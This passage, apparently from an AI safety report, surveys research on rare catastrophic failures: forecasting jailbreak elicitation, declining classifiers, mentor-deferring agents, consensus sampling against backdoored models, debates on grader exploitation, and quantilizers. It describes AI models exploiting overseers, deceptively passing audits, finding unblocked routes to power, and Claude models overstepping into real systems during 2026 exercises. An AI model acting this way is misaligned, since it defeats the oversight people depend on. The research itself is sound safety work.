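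### Forecasts from the most dangerous queries

A method that already works on large language models extrapolates from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues tested it at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on the first attempt may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. The researchers call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability.

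Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $k$. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, gives some reason to expect this pattern. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10<sup>−4</sup>. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has halved the exponent, so the forecast is 10<sup>−2</sup> for the worst in 10,000 and 10<sup>−1</sup> for the worst in 100,000. A developer could thus predict a serious problem from tests in which the model never once misbehaved.

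Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the formula to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small sample and forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a larger sample would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten most dangerous, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

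Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test with complete answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on misaligned choices, such as picking the power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question, when the model's instructions varied across 100,000 versions.

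Risk can also build up without any especially dangerous prompt. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 99.3%.

The forecasts assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes in that distribution or attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would take too much computation. The method therefore addresses the problem of scale described by the formula $m/(m+n+1)$, but not whether the tests resemble use.

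### A classifier that may decline

If a system may decline to answer, a guarantee can hold even when the inputs it receives in use look nothing like those it was tested on. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Beyond Perturbations* for classifiers with two possible answers. Their attacker may replace the inputs in use with any others, not just make small changes to them.

The learner first trains an ordinary classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. Next, $n$ natural test inputs are drawn at random from the same distribution, and the attacker, who knows $h$ and everything else, changes as many of them as it likes. The learner then sees the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, and decides which to decline.

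The learner must see the batch before choosing which inputs to decline. If it had to choose in advance, an attacker could find one input that it accepts and gets wrong, then submit that input a million times, for an error rate of 100%. When the learner sees the batch first, a million copies of one unusual input are suspicious.

The algorithm repeatedly looks for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs it has not yet declined. It declines every input on which the two disagree, and stops when no such classifier exists. In the maze with red doors, "is a door" and "is red" agree on all the training data. If the new batch is full of blue doors and red vases, the two rules disagree on nearly all of it, so the algorithm declines those inputs instead of guessing which rule is right.

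The proof that few errors remain uses the true rule, which agrees with $h$ on the training examples because $h$ classifies them all correctly. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would be a suitable rival, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never declines a training example, so it seldom declines natural inputs, which come from the same distribution.

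If $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of rules that the learner considers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the attacker does,

$$\text{errors}\le\epsilon^*,\qquad \text{natural inputs declined}\le\epsilon^*,\qquad \epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The error rate is a share of the submitted batch, and the second quantity is a share of the inputs before the attacker changed any. With $d=10$, a million examples and $\delta=1\%$, $\epsilon^*$ is about 2%. If the attacker changes a share $\Delta$ of the batch, the learner may decline up to $\epsilon^*+\Delta$ of it, so an attacker who changes the whole batch can make the learner decline all of it.

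The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Errors shrink with $\sqrt{d/n}$, compared with about $d/n$ in ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in general. For a class with a VC dimension of a million, a limit of 1% would take close to a trillion labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones.

The theorem assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and doesn't change between training and use. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below roughly $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is about 10% when $\eta$ is 1%. The algorithm also has to find the best-fitting rule in the class, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

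The theorem's main weakness for preventing catastrophes is that it limits only the share of errors in a batch. An error rate of two percent on a million inputs means 20,000 wrong answers, and an attacker may need only one. A chatbot also usually has to answer each prompt before the rest of the batch arrives.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent has to do something even when it declines to decide for itself, so work on agents usually assumes a mentor who can take over. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an idealised agent that keeps a set of its most probable models of the world and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across them. If that value is too low compared with what the mentor would probably achieve, the mentor acts instead.

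Cohen and Hutter prove that for any given kind of event that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing it with probability at least $1-\delta$. The designers don't have to know which events to worry about. The agent's models include some in which everything goes well until the first event of that kind, after which all reward stops forever. No observation can rule those models out before such an event happens, so a pessimistic agent avoids causing one. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

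The proof requires one of the world models the agent considers to be correct, and the agent needs far more computing power than any real machine has. Rarer or more complicated dangers require more pessimism, so no fixed level covers every event. The guarantee also doesn't cover events that the mentor has already caused.

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell use a more ordinary learning model in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In round $t$ the agent sees a situation $x_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and avoids catastrophe with probability $\mu(x_t,a_t)$. It tries to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds,

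$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,a_t).$$

Small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% likely to be safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a failure.

Their first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a constant rate forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. For example, an agent might face a series of unrelated rooms, each with two unmarked levers, one of which destroys everything. If it guesses in ten rooms, its chance of surviving is about one in a thousand.

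Their second result is positive: an algorithm exists for settings where mistakes can be catastrophic, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. As $T$ grows, the gap between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help. The agent asks when it is considering an action that the mentor has not taken in any sufficiently similar earlier situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions change the situations they later face, sometimes irreversibly.

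These results assume that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. That assumption is plausible for slightly altered pictures. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every new picture is far from all earlier ones, so an agent that compares pixels would have to ask the mentor nearly every time. An agent that uses a neural network to measure similarity could ask less often, but an attacker could build an input that the network wrongly scores as similar to earlier ones.

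The agent's safety depends just as much on the mentor, because the theorems compare the two. If the mentor makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 decisions, the agent may do the same. The experiments with briefly shown images suggest that adversarial inputs can also fool a human mentor.

The mentor must also respond in time, so asking does not help a car that has half a second to brake. Claude Mythos 5 would have lost little by asking before it uploaded a software package during the 2026 cybersecurity exercise, because the upload could have waited. But an agent also has to notice that it should ask, and Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite evidence that its target was real.

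### Outputs that several models agree on

A group of models can take the place of the mentor if enough of them are safe, even if nobody knows which ones. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose an algorithm for $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe. It picks a model at random, samples an output $y$ from it and asks every model how likely it was to produce $y$. With $p_{(1)}(y)\le p_{(2)}(y)\le\dots\le p_{(k)}(y)$ as those probabilities in increasing order, it accepts $y$ with probability

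$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{(i)}(y)}.$$

If it rejects $y$, it tries again, and after $R$ rejections it declines to answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe and would each produce a certain harmful output with probability 10<sup>−9</sup>, while the third produces it half the time. The algorithm draws that output about once in six rounds, but then accepts it with probability about 6 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. It therefore returns the output with probability 10<sup>−9</sup> per round, the same as a safe model. In general, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. This holds for every prompt and for any definition of harm, even if the other models are hostile.

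The price is again in refusals. Let $\Delta$ be the overlap of the safe models, which is 1 if they give every output the same probability and 0 if they have no outputs in common. If more than half of the models are safe, the chance of declining is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{s}\Big)^{R}.$$

With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, this is 35% after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty. Allowing fifty rounds also raises the limit on risk to fifty times the safe models' own risk, which is acceptable only if that risk is tiny.

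Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three image sources, one of which hid credit card numbers in its pictures. Nobody can detect these numbers by looking. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling produced none for 30 prompts. It declined 37% of prompts with one round and none with four. The test was small, and its results are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

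The method works well against planted backdoors because the defender doesn't have to find them, and an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k-s$ of the models. It works poorly against jailbreaks, because one jailbreak often works on many models and could make most of them unsafe at once. The method also suits short answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula, much better than essays, because two harmless models may word a long answer so differently that their overlap is almost zero.

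*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can greatly weaken consensus sampling, and proposes a version that never declines. The limit on risk already allows for hostile models, so the attacker may bring the risk closer to the limit but can't push it above. But a system that never declines must answer even when the safe models have no outputs in common, and in that case no answer has the group's agreement behind it.

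Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models share the same mistakes. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed, and some of the unanimous answers were wrong. It proposes checking how firmly the models agree. When shown evidence against their answer, the models abandoned a wrong consensus in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and a correct one in 3.3% to 5.5%. That difference helps in deciding when to decline, but the models still kept roughly three quarters or more of the wrong answers.

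## Whether exceptions matter when nothing searches for them

A system that fails on one input in a billion does little harm if its inputs arrive at random, but may do a lot if someone is looking for that input. In 2018 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether training can remove such exceptions. Other researchers have since argued that many exceptions can stay, as long as nothing capable is searching for them.

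### Maximising a score and acting on a value

The alignment researcher Alex Turner has made a detailed case for this view. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don’t design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, criticise AI designs built around a grader, which is a procedure that scores plans. A grader could be a model of what a person would say about each plan, or a formula that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce. The criticism, together with Turner's alternative, has four premises:

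- Any grader that people can build will badly overrate some plans.
- A system that mainly wants high scores has a reason to look for those plans, and it finds them more easily as it becomes more capable.
- A system can instead have values that influence its decisions without being a quantity that it maximises.
- If such a system can predict where its own thinking will lead, it will avoid thoughts that would fool it, because being fooled would get it less of what it values.

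Turner's *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022) concludes that an AI can be aligned without a grader that evaluates every plan correctly.

The standard illustration is a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who wants to do whatever she would rate as hard work, or a child who wants to work hard. Suppose she finds the gym teacher attractive and, without noticing, overrates plans that involve the gym. A child who cares about her ratings will exploit this error after discovering it and then look for bigger ones, while a child who cares about working hard has no reason to do either.

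The second premise draws on the optimizer's curse, which is that the best-looking of many options tends to be worse than it looks. Suppose a grader wildly overrates one plan in a million. Someone who considers three plans has a three in a million chance of meeting one of these. A search through ten million random plans has a 99.995% chance of including at least one, and will then choose it. Turner claims to consider at most three plans in most planning sessions, so the curse is weak for a person but extremely strong for a system that searches everything.

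For the third premise, Turner describes a value as a large collection of learned rules. A liking for candy might consist of a few thousand rules such as "if hungry and candy is obtainable, make getting candy a subgoal". Someone who lost a few of these rules would still like candy. The rules determine actions and direct thought, and nothing in the person's mind searches for the situation that would activate them most strongly.

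The fourth premise covers rules that would go wrong in some situation. Turner imagines a man who is kind except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he will stay away from the house and try to change. Similarly, an AI that values diamonds could predict that imagining a manipulative superintelligence in detail might trick it into a bad plan. It would expect few diamonds from that line of thought, so it would work on its manufacturing methods instead. This requires the system to recognise the danger before it starts thinking about the plan.

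### Whether the problem has only moved

Rohin Shah replied that putting the right value into a system is as prone to error as building the right grader. The mother might accidentally raise a child who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. This child doesn't do what the mother wanted, despite not trying to fool anyone. Shah doesn't think either the values or the grader must be perfect, and doubts that anyone knows which kind of error does less damage.

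Turner answered that a system with different values isn't searching for the differences. For example, a child who likes mocha while the parent likes latte doesn't look for drinks the parent would hate. Turner accepted that an AI with bad values could still kill everyone, but considered this separate from the optimizer's curse.

Shah also questioned whether Turner's two kinds of system differ. Turner had sketched a program for an AI that values diamonds, which proposes five changes to its current plan, predicts their consequences, and adopts a change if it leads to more diamonds. Shah thought this looked like a search that maximises a grader's output. Turner replied that a true grader-maximiser would evaluate plans by what its diamond detector would report, and its training would have taught it to devise plans to trick the detector. Turner admitted to having no good general definition of the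 distinction. Shah pointed out that both designs depend on some part of the system recognising when a plan would deceive it, and that a good enough grader could do this too.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that the conflict is still there but harder to see. If the AI's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the AI may find a plan that it regards as a clever way to make diamonds but the programmer regards as an exploit. After the two researchers talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing. Turner then clarified that the criticism applies only when the grader's output is the main or only thing the system optimises, and that using a grader to compare a few plans is fine.

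Wei Dai's objection concerns the fourth premise. In a long exchange about *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Dai pointed out that people already avoid dangerous lines of thought in roughly the way Turner describes, yet still invent cults and destructive ideologies. Turner replied that in most such cases other people are deliberately spreading the ideas. Dai thought that many crazy philosophies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner partly conceded, accepting that dangerous thoughts may be more common than assumed in the essay.

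Dai added that a very capable AI might have to do as much searching as a whole society does. If one plan in a billion is dangerously persuasive, a person who considers three plans a day for 80 years has about a one in 11,000 chance of ever thinking of one. Eight billion such people would think of about 24 every day. An AI that does the thinking of a whole society would think of them at the same rate unless its caution improved along with its output. Turner expects its caution to improve, because a reflective AI would want to avoid fooling itself, but gives no estimate of how reliable that caution would be.

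Another commenter doubted that values would remain a collection of rules. Someone who dislikes spiders may accept a bet to spend a night in a haunted house because the bet doesn't make them think of spiders. A more reflective person notices the pattern, adopts "no spiders" as an explicit goal and checks every plan against it. The commenter expected a mature AI to turn all its values into explicit goals and then optimise them hard, which would bring back the original problem. A second commenter replied that the old rules would still determine which goals the AI adopts and how it pursues them.

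Turner's argument seems to show that a system can be capable without looking for its own exceptions, but not that training will produce such a system with the intended values. Turner also agrees that small changes in the strength of different values could sometimes cause sudden large changes in behaviour, and calls this a key source of danger.

### Only the dangerous inputs that a system meets

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a similar tolerance for error without relying on Turner's account of values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that an AI with strange motivations can still be safe if it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. A dangerous input is one that gives the AI an opportunity to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. Strange behaviour is tolerable on inputs that never occur or that offer no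 such opportunity.

Carlsmith compares this to image classification. Classifiers fail on adversarial pictures that wouldn't fool a person, which suggests that their concept of a cat differs from ours. They are still reliable enough for many real uses, including on pictures unlike their training data. An AI's concept of honesty might likewise differ slightly from ours, a variant Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", and the AI might still be honest whenever it matters. Two honest people can also disagree about odd hypothetical cases.

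Carlsmith also contrasts recognising cats with producing the most cat-like image possible. The second task requires a much more accurate concept, because the search favours the images on which the concept is most wrong. Carlsmith wants an AI to use "don't go rogue" as a filter, rejecting actions that fail it and choosing among the rest on other grounds. This is closer to recognition. It resembles the standard of acceptable behaviour, but applies only to inputs the AI will meet.

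The comparison has a weakness, because an agent's actions help determine which situations it meets next, while a classifier's outputs don't affect which pictures it is given. An agent with a goal may move towards the situations where its filter fails, even if it isn't trying to defeat the filter.

Carlsmith was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that current methods will produce AIs with alien drives and that superintelligent versions would cause human extinction. In material published with the book, they accept that today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations very unlike their training. But they write that a superintelligent AI would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. A small difference between what it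 wants and what people want would then matter, because strong optimisation finds the options where the two conflict.

Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could make a system more capable only in settings where it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. In the 2026 cybersecurity exercises, Claude models reached real systems that should have been inaccessible, which shows how this can go wrong.

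Carlsmith also concedes that a filter may fail against an AI with ambitious long-term goals, because of what alignment researchers call the "nearest unblocked" strategy. If developers forbid lying, the AI may find a way to take power that technically involves no lies. The danger increases with the number of possible routes to power. If a set of prohibitions independently blocks each route with 99% probability, the chance that it blocks all of them is 90% for ten routes but 0.004% for a thousand. Carlsmith thinks that even an AI with perfect human ethics might find some permissible way to take over if it had enough options. Restricting the AI's options is therefore a large part of Carlsmith's proposal.

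A commenter on *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* thought this concession more damaging than Carlsmith did. If the AI plans towards an outcome and its prohibitions get in the way, its planning works against them, and more effectively as the AI becomes smarter. The commenter suggested giving the AI the goal of keeping people in control, so that its planning would support the restrictions. This could help, but if the AI's idea of "keeping people in control" were slightly wrong, it would come under the same pressure as any other maximised goal.

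Carlsmith's position is strongest for AIs of intermediate ability, which have few ways to take over and can help with safety research. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligent systems with alien drives, but still calls relying on such systems' restraint extremely dangerous.

### Who might do the searching

The most familiar searcher for exceptions is a human attacker. In a reply to *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?*, one commenter argued that language models had no planning module that would search for exceptions, so they needed adversarial robustness only because the public could send them adversarial prompts. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, when language models run as agents that plan and act over many steps. But a model used only by trusted people on trusted material still faces much less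 searching than a public chatbot.

Another AI can also do the searching, as the program that learned to beat KataGo did.

The system itself may also search for exceptions, even if it doesn't want to fool itself. Turner accepts that one value can mislead another, as when someone who wants a gold-plated laptop argues that buying it will help the economy. Claude Mythos 5 did something similar when it interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue its task.

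Training is also a search, though not an intentional one. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, so if a scoring error is easy to reach, training will tend to find it.

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examines which alignment methods expose a fallible overseer to this kind of search. It distinguishes the main system, which developers want to align, from a helper, another AI that trains or checks the main system. FAR.AI worries more about weaknesses in the helper because they can make the main system misaligned, whereas an aligned main system that an attacker can occasionally fool is not necessarily dangerous.

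The table gives FAR.AI's ratings, which it describes as subjective.

| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned model of human ratings | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AIs help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
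| Imitating a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Using AI tools only to audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In the first two methods, the helper's judgement is the training signal, so the main system can succeed in training by exploiting the helper. More human feedback can correct some errors, but the main system may find new ones faster than people can respond, or learn to fool them as well.

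Imitation puts much less pressure on the helper, because training rewards the system for matching examples rather than for raising a score. But it reaches only about human performance. The fourth method tries to go further by letting a model ask copies of itself questions, then training a new model to imitate the result. The model has no incentive to ask questions that would fool its copies, but one bad answer could spread through the rest.

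An audit tool gives no training signal, so the main system has little opportunity to learn how to fool it. Developers can still end up selecting for a system that fools the audit if they keep adjusting their training until the system passes, much as researchers can overfit to a test set. A system that knows about the audit and has long-term aims might also try to pass it deceptively.

FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It used "solved" to mean only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It therefore favoured alignment methods that still work when some of the AIs involved are vulnerable.

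### Low average error and large losses

A mathematical result shows why training against a fallible overseer is risky. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study a reward model $\hat R$ that approximates the true reward $R$. Its average error on data from a distribution $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$, as a share of the range of true rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{|\hat R-R|}{\operatorname{range}(R)}\right]\le\varepsilon .$$

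They prove that for any fixed positive $\varepsilon$, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model can meet this condition while a policy that maximises $\hat R$ has large regret, meaning it earns far less true reward than the best policy.

Their theorem covers agents that act over many steps, but an example with a single choice shows why it holds. Suppose an agent can choose among many plans, of which 300 are worth 0 and the rest are worth 1. At least one of the worthless plans must make up no more than 1/300 of the data. If a reward model scores that plan as 2 and every other plan correctly, its average error is at most 2/300, or about 0.67%. But an agent that maximises the model's score will always choose that plan, and so get 0 when it could have got 1.

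A small enough error does guarantee a small loss if the data cover every option. In the single-choice case, if every plan has a probability of at least $p$ in the data, the loss is at most $\varepsilon/p$. With 10,000 equally likely plans, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% requires an average error of at most one in a million. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> plans, so such a guarantee would require an impossibly accurate model.

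Fluri and colleagues also show that the problem can persist when developers penalise the policy during training for moving away from a trusted one, as they often do with language models. They establish that a harmful combination of data and reward model can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Even so, their result shows that a low test error isn't enough to make a reward model safe to maximise.

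### Choosing at random from the best plans

One response is to limit the search. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to systems that maximise. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of plans $\gamma$, such as the plans that a competent person might produce. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before, so for any measure of harm $c$ that is never negative,

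$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

The bound holds even if nobody can measure the harm and the score is badly wrong.

Suppose $q$ is 0.01 and the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001, because one plan in 1,000 causes a catastrophe with a harm of 1. The quantilizer's expected harm is then at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches this limit if the score wrongly ranks every catastrophic plan in the top 1%, where such plans would make up a tenth of the choices. If the catastrophic plans are spread evenly through the ranking, the expected harm stays at 0.001. A system that picks the highest-scoring plan could have an expected harm of 1.

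Limiting expected harm this way lowers performance. If the scores are accurate and normally distributed, the top 1% of plans average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million plans averages about 4.9. An excellent plan that the trusted source would produce once in a billion tries comes up at most once in ten million when sampling from the top 1%. Reducing $q$ to 0.001 raises the average to about 3.4 standard deviations, but it also raises the limit on expected harm to 1, which gives no protection in this example.

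A 10% chance of catastrophe is also far too high for most purposes. Keeping the risk below one in a million with $q$ at 0.01 would require that fewer than one in 100 million plans from the trusted distribution cause a catastrophe. The bound weakens further if a system uses a quantilizer more than once. If it picks each of three successive steps from its top 1%, a harmful combination of steps can become a million times as likely.

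Quantilizers also limit only the system's own search. The bound compares the system with its trusted distribution in the same situation, but an attacker who can choose the situation may find a prompt for which the trusted plans are themselves harmful.
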